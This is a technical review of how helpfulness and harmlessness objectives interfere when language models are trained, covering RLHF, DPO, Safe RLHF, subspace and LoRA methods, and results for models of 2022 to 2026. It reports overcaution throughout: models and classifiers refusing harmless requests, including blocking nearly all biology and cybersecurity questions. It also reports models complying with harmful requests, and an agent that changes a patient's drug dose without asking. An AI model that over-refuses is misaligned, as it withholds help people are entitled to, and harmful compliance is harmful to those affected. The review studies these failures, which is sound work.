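# Multi-objective alignment of language models: how objectives interfere and how subspace methods try to prevent it

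## Training one model on several preferences

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a single language model to meet several standards of behaviour, most often helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then adjust how it answers people in a shorter phase called post-training. Much of this phase relies on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Which answer is better depends on the standard, or *objective*, and training a model to be more harmless often makes it less helpful. Some researchers try to reduce this conflict by changing the data or the way the objectives are combined into one score. Others work directly on the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They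 try to give each objective its own directions of change, so that learning one doesn't interfere with the others.

### One request, two rankings

Helpfulness and safety can conflict when a request has both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a prompt that asks for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The person asking may be setting up a fireworks display or building a weapon. OpenAI's o3, whose safety training taught it to either comply or refuse, gave the full calculation. When the researchers reworded the prompt to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although the prompt asked for the same information.

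A rater would choose the calculation if judging only helpfulness, and the refusal if judging only harmlessness. GPT-5, whose training rewarded whatever help the safety policy allowed, gave a third answer. It withheld the numbers but pointed to the fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors.

### From comparisons to a trained model

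The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the same pair could have opposite labels in the two datasets.

To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

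P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. A reward model is a network that estimates r. It is trained to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this drives the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

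average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, π₀ is the same for the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about the penalised problem: its best solution makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison both responses share the prompt, so that term cancels and leaves a loss containing nothing but the two models' probabilities:

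L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

When training begins, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the update.

### Several objectives in one score

Both routes optimise a single number, so several objectives have to be combined into one, a step called scalarisation. The simplest form is a weighted sum of rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. DPO can combine losses in the same way. Each objective has its own preference pairs and its own loss, and training minimises w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weighted loss.

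Suppose the three answers to the fireworks request had the following scores, invented for illustration.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Partial help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, partial help scores highest. When helpfulness has more than three quarters of the weight, the full calculation scores highest, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying helpfulness by safety, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total score of zero, however helpful it is. Dai and colleagues instead maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm.

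Some models can be compared without weighting the objectives. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto front. These terms also apply to single answers. In the table, partial help dominates the refusal, but neither partial help nor the full calculation dominates the other.

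A model that maximises a weighted sum of objectives with all weights positive must be Pareto optimal, since any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that this guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, because the neglected objective might then be improvable without making the others worse. Some Pareto-optimal models also can't be found by maximising a weighted sum. If the only available models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), nothing dominates the third, yet no choice of weights selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its sum is always 0.4, while one of the other two always has a sum of at least 0.5. The guarantee also applies only to the model with the highest possible sum, and training may stop well short of it.

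### Unavoidable conflict and avoidable interference

When a model's harmlessness score rises and its helpfulness score falls, the drop in helpfulness can have two causes. The first is unavoidable conflict, where no response can satisfy both objectives. An answer to the fireworks request cannot both include the firing numbers and omit them, so a model that withholds them gives up something a legitimate user wanted. A training method can at most make the trade-off the developer intends. The second cause is avoidable interference, which a better method could prevent. If training on harmlessness makes the model flatly refuse the fireworks request, it loses helpfulness unnecessarily, because an equally harmless and more useful answer exists. Training either failed to find that answer or destroyed the model's ability to give it.

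Opposite labels on a preference pair do not settle which case applies. When response a wins on one objective and b on the other, a response c may exist that beats both on both objectives, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. DPO on the original pair will not find c. One loss raises a relative to b and the other does the reverse, so with equal weights their sum is lowest when the model's preference between the two matches the reference model's. Li and colleagues therefore have the model write candidates for c and train it to prefer them to a and b. How often a suitable c exists depends on the prompt, and it may be rare for plainly malicious ones.

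*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when safety and usefulness have to conflict. It uses 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Its worst-case measure of usefulness leaves out the malicious versions, because such requests often permit little safe help. When models stayed safe on both the benign and the ambiguous prompt, their usefulness was only 0.04 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the ambiguous one. These were probably the easier cases, but they show that much of the apparent conflict on ambiguous requests is avoidable.

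Interference can also appear among objectives that do not obviously conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems correctly, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell under nearly every training method while the other two objectives improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same procedure, eight of ten methods improved all three. The objectives alone therefore do not determine whether accuracy falls, although a weaker model may also have a worse Pareto front.

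### Gradients, projections and low-rank changes

The methods that try to prevent interference act on the weight change itself. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If a model has two weights and the first objective's gradient is g₁ = (2, 1), a step of −0.1 · g₁ lowers that objective's loss by about 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5.

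The effect of the same step on a second objective depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If g₂ = (1, −1), the inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, and the second loss also falls, by about 0.1. If g₂ = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1, and the second loss rises by about 0.1. Gradients are usually said to conflict when their inner product is negative. When it is zero, they are orthogonal, and a small step for one objective does not change the other's loss. These first-order statements hold for steps so small that the curvature of the loss does not matter. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) stresses that conflict does no harm by itself, since following the averaged gradient still lowers the average loss.

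Orthogonal projection removes the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. Suppose the protected direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and the proposed update is g = (2, 1, 3). The inner product of u and g is 2, so the part of g along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose inner product with u is zero. To protect several directions, one computes g − UUᵀg, where the columns of the matrix U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the rest. The protected subspace is the set of all linear combinations of those columns. If the gradient of an earlier objective lies inside this subspace, the projected update leaves that objective unchanged to first order.

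Subspace methods usually choose which directions to protect using the singular value decomposition, or SVD. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and SVD writes W as a sum of pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each piece takes the part of the input along vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It triples the input (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Keeping only the piece with singular value 3 gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which still triples (1, 1) but sends (1, −1) to zero. The inputs that a matrix sends to zero make up its null space.

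Most experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of training W directly. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to reduce the resources that training needs. The original matrix W₀ stays frozen, and the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In three dimensions, B might be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (1, −1, 0). Their product is a 3 × 3 matrix determined by six numbers instead of nine. For the input (2, 1, 0), A gives 1, and the layer's output changes by (1, 0, 2). For the input (1, 1, 5), A gives 0, and the output does not change. If a method could choose A so that its null space contained every input important to an earlier objective, the layer's behaviour on those inputs would stay the same.

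For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 (16 columns in B, 16 rows in A) trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. LoRA does not appear to limit performance much in this kind of work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it matches full training at the data sizes typical of post-training and in reinforcement learning, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds its capacity.

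### Training jointly or in turn

With several objectives, a developer can train on all of them together or on one after another. In joint training each update follows a combined gradient such as w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. In sequential training the developer finishes with the first objective and then follows g₂ alone. *Sim+Real*, a paper on predicting physical systems, sets out the difference in algebra that carries over directly. For a step of size η, the first loss changes by approximately

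- −η(w₁‖g₁‖² + w₂ g₁·g₂) in joint training
- −η g₁·g₂ in the second stage of sequential training

where ‖g₁‖² is the inner product of g₁ with itself. As *Sim+Real* (2026) observes, the sequential expression has no term that works to improve the earlier objective. With the conflicting gradients above, (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and equal weights, a joint step of size 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.2, while a sequential step raises it by 0.1.

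Sequential training remains attractive because preference data for a new objective often arrives after the model is finished, and training in sequence avoids starting again. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that it can undo earlier gains, but does not always. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using DPO and LoRA, and at the start of each stage they reset the reference model to the result of the previous one, so the DPO loss measured movement from the latest model. On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training on harmlessness undid much of an earlier gain in helpfulness. The share of helpfulness pairs on which the model had improved over the base model fell from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent, where 50 is neutral. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the model was trained on harmlessness first and kept that gain after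 helpfulness training, at 95.6 per cent before and 95.9 after.

*STAGE* (2026) adds objectives to the reward one at a time and keeps the earlier ones active. Developers can also train a separate model for each objective and then merge the weights. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this option alongside sequential training.

Methods that look for one update acceptable to every objective need all the gradients at once, so they assume joint training. Methods that protect a subspace mostly assume training on one preference at a time, because they use an earlier stage of training to identify the directions to protect. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies SVD to the weight change produced by training on the first preference, then projects the updates for the next preference onto directions that the first one barely uses.

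## How far helpfulness and harmlessness trade off in trained models

A "trade-off between helpfulness and safety" can mean any of three losses: harmful compliance, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), or a loss of general ability, for example in mathematics. Researchers usually measure harmful compliance by attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A training run can cause any of these losses without the others, so a single figure can mislead. For example, a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Helpfulness scores from raters or reward models are also ambiguous, because they fall both when a model over-refuses and when it rightly declines a malicious request.

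### Anthropic's first assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to measure the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to a model and compared two replies at each turn. In helpfulness conversations they picked the better reply. In red-teaming conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, then used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 52 billion parameters, some on the helpfulness data alone and others on both kinds of data.

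The models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were much less harmful and still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred responses from the best model trained for both to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though the researchers advised caution about that comparison.

Earlier versions had over-refused badly. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. On red-teaming prompts, one model's scores were already at the top of the range covered by the human-labelled replies, while on helpfulness prompts they were still in the ordinary range. Being helpful takes more skill than being harmless, because a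 reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on harmlessness, and a model can learn to give it just by recognising harmful requests.

The data collection method added to the problem. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the over-refusal, which suggests that much of it was avoidable.

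Training lowered scores on benchmarks of general ability in the small models but not in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from small models. Anthropic next took models trained only to be helpful and used feedback from an AI to train them to be harmless (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, the 2023 method of Dai and colleagues, treats harmlessness as a limit to respect. It solves

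maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

where R is a reward model for helpfulness and C is a cost model, trained to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. A larger d makes the limit stricter. Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the limit applies to the average. This leaves a gap. With d = 0, three answers with costs of −3, −3 and +4 satisfy the limit, although the last one is harmful.

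The algorithm turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises the average of R minus λ times the left-hand side of the limit. During training, λ grows when the average cost is too high, which gives harm more weight, and shrinks when the model meets the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. A model that is already safe therefore gains little by becoming more evasive.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89 per cent of comparisons. Both objectives could improve because Alpaca was evidently far from the Pareto front. The test prompts centred on safety topics, so the result is weak evidence about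 over-refusal on everyday requests.

The researchers also trained models on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. A finer search over ν might have closed much of this gap, because Safe RLHF's limit on cost probably helps by finding a good weight, not by providing a better kind of score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with fixed reward and cost models and a KL penalty, the best model under the limit is also the best model for R − λC at the right λ.

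Several groups have since built on the method. Chittepu and colleagues apply the limit while the model generates its answers, without changing the weights. They also list variants that replace the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee (HC-RLHF) or do without reinforcement learning (SafeDPO). Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide the convergence guarantee that the original method lacked. They also criticise the original's dependence on two learned models, either of which may be inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

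Safe RLHF did badly in at least one later test on a stronger model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had a low attack success rate. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that rate rose from 1.36 to 14.39 per cent. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 96.15 to 52.55 per cent. The researchers were promoting a competing method, but they say they ran the official code of the methods they compared.

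### Correlated scores in Phi-2

Another way to look for a trade-off is to score many answers from one model on both objectives. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this for Phi-2, a small open model, in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, using a separate reward model for each objective. They report a Spearman correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness of −0.51 on prompts from HH-RLHF and −0.61 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

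These correlations are weak evidence of interference because they come from a single model's answers to a mix of innocent and malicious prompts. If Phi-2 refuses one malicious request and complies with another, the refusal scores well on harmlessness and the compliance scores well on helpfulness. That alone produces a negative correlation, regardless of how training affected the model. The reward models were also only 73 to 78 per cent accurate.

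In the same paper, Fu and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by fine-tuning Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B separately on the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. None of the four resulting models improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-2's harmlessness score rose from −0.54 to −0.15 while its helpfulness score fell from 1.66 to 0.87. On HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score rose from 0.47 to 1.35 while its harmlessness score fell from −0.17 to −0.55.

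### One model, three sets of preferences

Niu and colleagues' baselines isolate the effect of the preference data. They are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained by DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF in three ways. DPO-H uses the annotators' helpfulness rankings, DPO-S uses their labels of each answer as safe or unsafe, and DPO-Mix uses equal parts of both. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful requests.

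| Training | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Qwen, AdvBench | Qwen, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 1.36 | 7.50 | 34.15 | 1.28 | 13.83 |
| DPO-H (helpfulness) | 37.41 | 57.32 | 89.08 | 1.47 | 14.67 |
| DPO-S (safety) | 0.06 | 5.67 | 14.83 | 1.67 | 18.33 |
| DPO-Mix (both) | 3.84 | 15.58 | 23.26 | 2.24 | 18.67 |

Helpfulness training removed much of Llama's resistance to harmful requests. Mixing in safety data restored most of it, but the resulting model was still less safe than the released model on six of seven safety tests.

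Part of the trade-off comes from conflicts in the training data. Annotators can rank the answer that complies with a harmful prompt as the more helpful one, and training on such pairs directly teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

The table covers only harmful compliance, so it doesn't show whether DPO-S made Llama over-refuse. General ability fell in all three cases. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 75.44 per cent to between 59.97 and 63.76 per cent. The helpfulness-trained model scored lowest, so the loss was not specific to safety training.

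Qwen barely changed under the same procedure. Even safety training did not lower its attack success rate on AdvBench or HarmBench. The most likely explanation is that DPO had little effect on Qwen here, so its results are not good evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible.

### Agents trained on safety and helpfulness in turn

In most of these tests, the safe response is to refuse. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) instead studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. For agents, the safe choice is often to check something before acting. The tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 requests in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

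In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired up attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA. Some learned only safety or only helpfulness, some learned one and then the other, and some learned from pairs ranked by the average of the two scores. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. One model scored the training data and another scored the test, which guards against an agent scoring well merely because it learned the first judge's quirks.

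Plaut expected helpfulness training to wipe out safe behaviour, as earlier studies of chatbots had found. But the four models already behaved unsafely on ToolEmu, so they had little safety to lose. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first, then on helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain survived:

persistence = (S after both stages − S after helpfulness only) / (S after safety only − S after helpfulness only)

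where S is the safety score. If helpfulness training alone gave 1.0, safety training alone gave 2.5 and the sequence gave 2.26 (invented figures), persistence would be 1.26/1.5, or 84 per cent. The measured average was also 84 per cent, with individual results from 64 to 105 per cent.

The helpfulness gain did not last in the same way when safety training came second. On average, only 4 to 11 per cent of it survived, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. So whether sequential training destroyed the earlier objective depended heavily on which objective was trained first.

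Plaut also compared each trained model with its starting point and found that, across all training configurations, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once followed the same trend.

The tasks do not seem to force this trade-off. Across the attempts in the training data, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some of the 27 models did well on both. With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then completes the task typically scores 3 on both, but training did not produce this behavior.

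Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO itself or some more basic interaction between the two objectives. The combined training also used much less data, about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs depending on the judge, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut only partly compensated for this by training on the combined data three times.

There are also competing explanations for why safety persisted. Safe and helpful behaviour may overlap for agents, so that a safety-trained model is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Alternatively, the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out. This would explain both halves of the result, because weak training would barely disturb earlier safety gains and would add little helpfulness for later safety training to remove. The DPO penalty for moving away from the reference model is a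 less likely cause, because it applied equally in the first stage, where the models changed much more. The experiment covers only one benchmark and one training method.

### Rewarding something better than a refusal

If refusal is the only safe answer that training rewards, a safer model will refuse more. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. The safety score depends on how serious a violation is. A model can earn the helpfulness score by doing the task, or by explaining clearly why it can't and offering safe alternatives. A bare refusal therefore receives a low reward even though it is safe.

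The experiment compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One version learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give safe completions, meaning the most helpful answers that the safety policy allows. An automated grader scored both versions' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use.

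On dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion model violated the policy less often. On benign and malicious prompts the two models were about equally safe, except that the safe-completion model had slightly more violations on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

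The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the grading scale. The grader gave 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to safety advice and 3 to concrete alternatives, so declining more constructively was enough to raise the score. The small gain on benign prompts suggests that the method only modestly reduced over-refusal in the strict sense.

In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also preferred the safe-completion model. They found it more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30 per cent of the time, with ties making up the rest. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. Since the two models differed only in their safety training, this is good evidence that refusal training had reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

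The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3. However, the two models differ in much more than safety training.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. This approach, safe completion, comes close to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra safety report, quoted in the review *GPT-6 Astra*, the company still trains its models to "refuse or safely complete some dual-use requests". Safe completion cannot remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when a user asks for dangerous details.

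### The leading models of 2026

Leading models still show the trade-off in cybersecurity and biology, but much less on ordinary requests. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes high rates of harmless answers to harmful single-turn requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 still shows the trade-off on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic reports that it refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

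Much of the current over-refusal comes from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content, rather than from the language model itself. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has classifiers on top, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely over-refused on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but gave some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

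With its classifiers on, Fable 5 blocked far more in sensitive fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handing the work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These benchmarks contain far more technical questions than everyday use does. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says about 5 per cent of a user's ordinary queries go to the weaker model.

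Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but it is still more likely to block requests than Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. These errors come from a classifier separate from the language model, so changing how the model's weights store each objective would not remove them. Reducing them requires a more accurate classifier or a different threshold.

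OpenAI has also made its models stricter on hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where users try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether Astra became less helpful with legitimate security work. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI flags as potentially high risk. Because this approach uses information about the user that isn't in the prompt, OpenAI can be stricter with some people without being as strict with everyone else.

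## Conflicts in preference data and reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in the preference data, before the language model is trained. If some comparisons favour complying with a request and others favour refusing, a reward model trained on them has to reward both with a single score. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

### The two halves of HH-RLHF

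Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, drawn from ordinary requests, and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, drawn from red-teaming. Each pair has only one label, so the conflict is between pairs. The better reply usually gives users what they asked for in the helpfulness data, but usually gives them less of it in the harmlessness data. To score both kinds of pair correctly, a reward model has to use the prompt to distinguish ordinary requests from red-teaming.

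Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other, which means the preference it had learned was wrong there rather than just irrelevant. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved the problem, especially in larger models. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. If larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, as the researchers suggest, much of this interference is avoidable.

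Poor harmlessness data also causes some of the conflict. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had marked as the less harmful option. The model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8 per cent of them. In another 44.5 per cent, it was harmless because it had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were still harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to give failed answers a high score, which needlessly works against helpfulness.

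The two halves also cover different topics. The helpfulness half has a lot about cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half has more about crime and uses words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often. A model could learn to treat those words as signs of a harmful request. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on HH-RLHF and found that the resulting over-refusal differed between demographic groups.

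### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured what a reward model loses when it learns both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three sizes each of two small open model families, SmolLM2 and GPT-2. They trained each of the six models on helpfulness alone, on harmlessness alone and on both together, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 54 reward models. They then tested whether each reward model scored the correct answer highest on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks.

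Their main measure is *retention*. Take all the test questions that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right. Retention is the share of those that the mixed model also gets right:

retention = |C_HS ∩ (C_H ∪ C_S)| / |C_H ∪ C_S|

where C_H, C_S and C_HS are the sets of questions answered correctly by the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models. If the two single-objective models get 80 questions right between them and the mixed model gets 50 of those right, retention is 0.625. The measured averages were 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks.

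The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Mixed model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary instructions) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.958 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (one reply answers a similar but different instruction) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.238 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.864 |
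| XSTest, should respond (harmless prompts with alarming words) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.677 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.426 |

AlpacaEval Hard had the highest retention of all 25 tasks, and LLMBar Neighbor had the lowest. Among harmlessness tasks, retention was highest (0.872) for refusing offensive requests and lowest (0.326) on Do Not Answer, another set of requests that a model should refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed training preserves simple behaviours, such as plain refusals, and degrades more specialised ones.

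Low retention does not always mean that the mixed model lost a skill. On XSTest, the harmlessness model nearly always preferred the refusal, and the helpfulness model nearly always preferred the answer. Neither could distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, and each scored little better than guessing when averaged over both kinds. The mixed model averaged 75 per cent. Its retention is still well below 1 because, on almost every prompt, one of the two single-objective models preferred the correct response.

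The LLMBar result has a similar problem. Tanwar and Atanasova think harmlessness training made the models better at rejecting answers that only look helpful. But on AlpacaEval Hard, which uses ordinary instructions, the harmlessness models preferred the worse answer about 84 per cent of the time. They may simply be biased against helpful-looking answers, which would raise their scores on LLMBar because such answers are wrong there.

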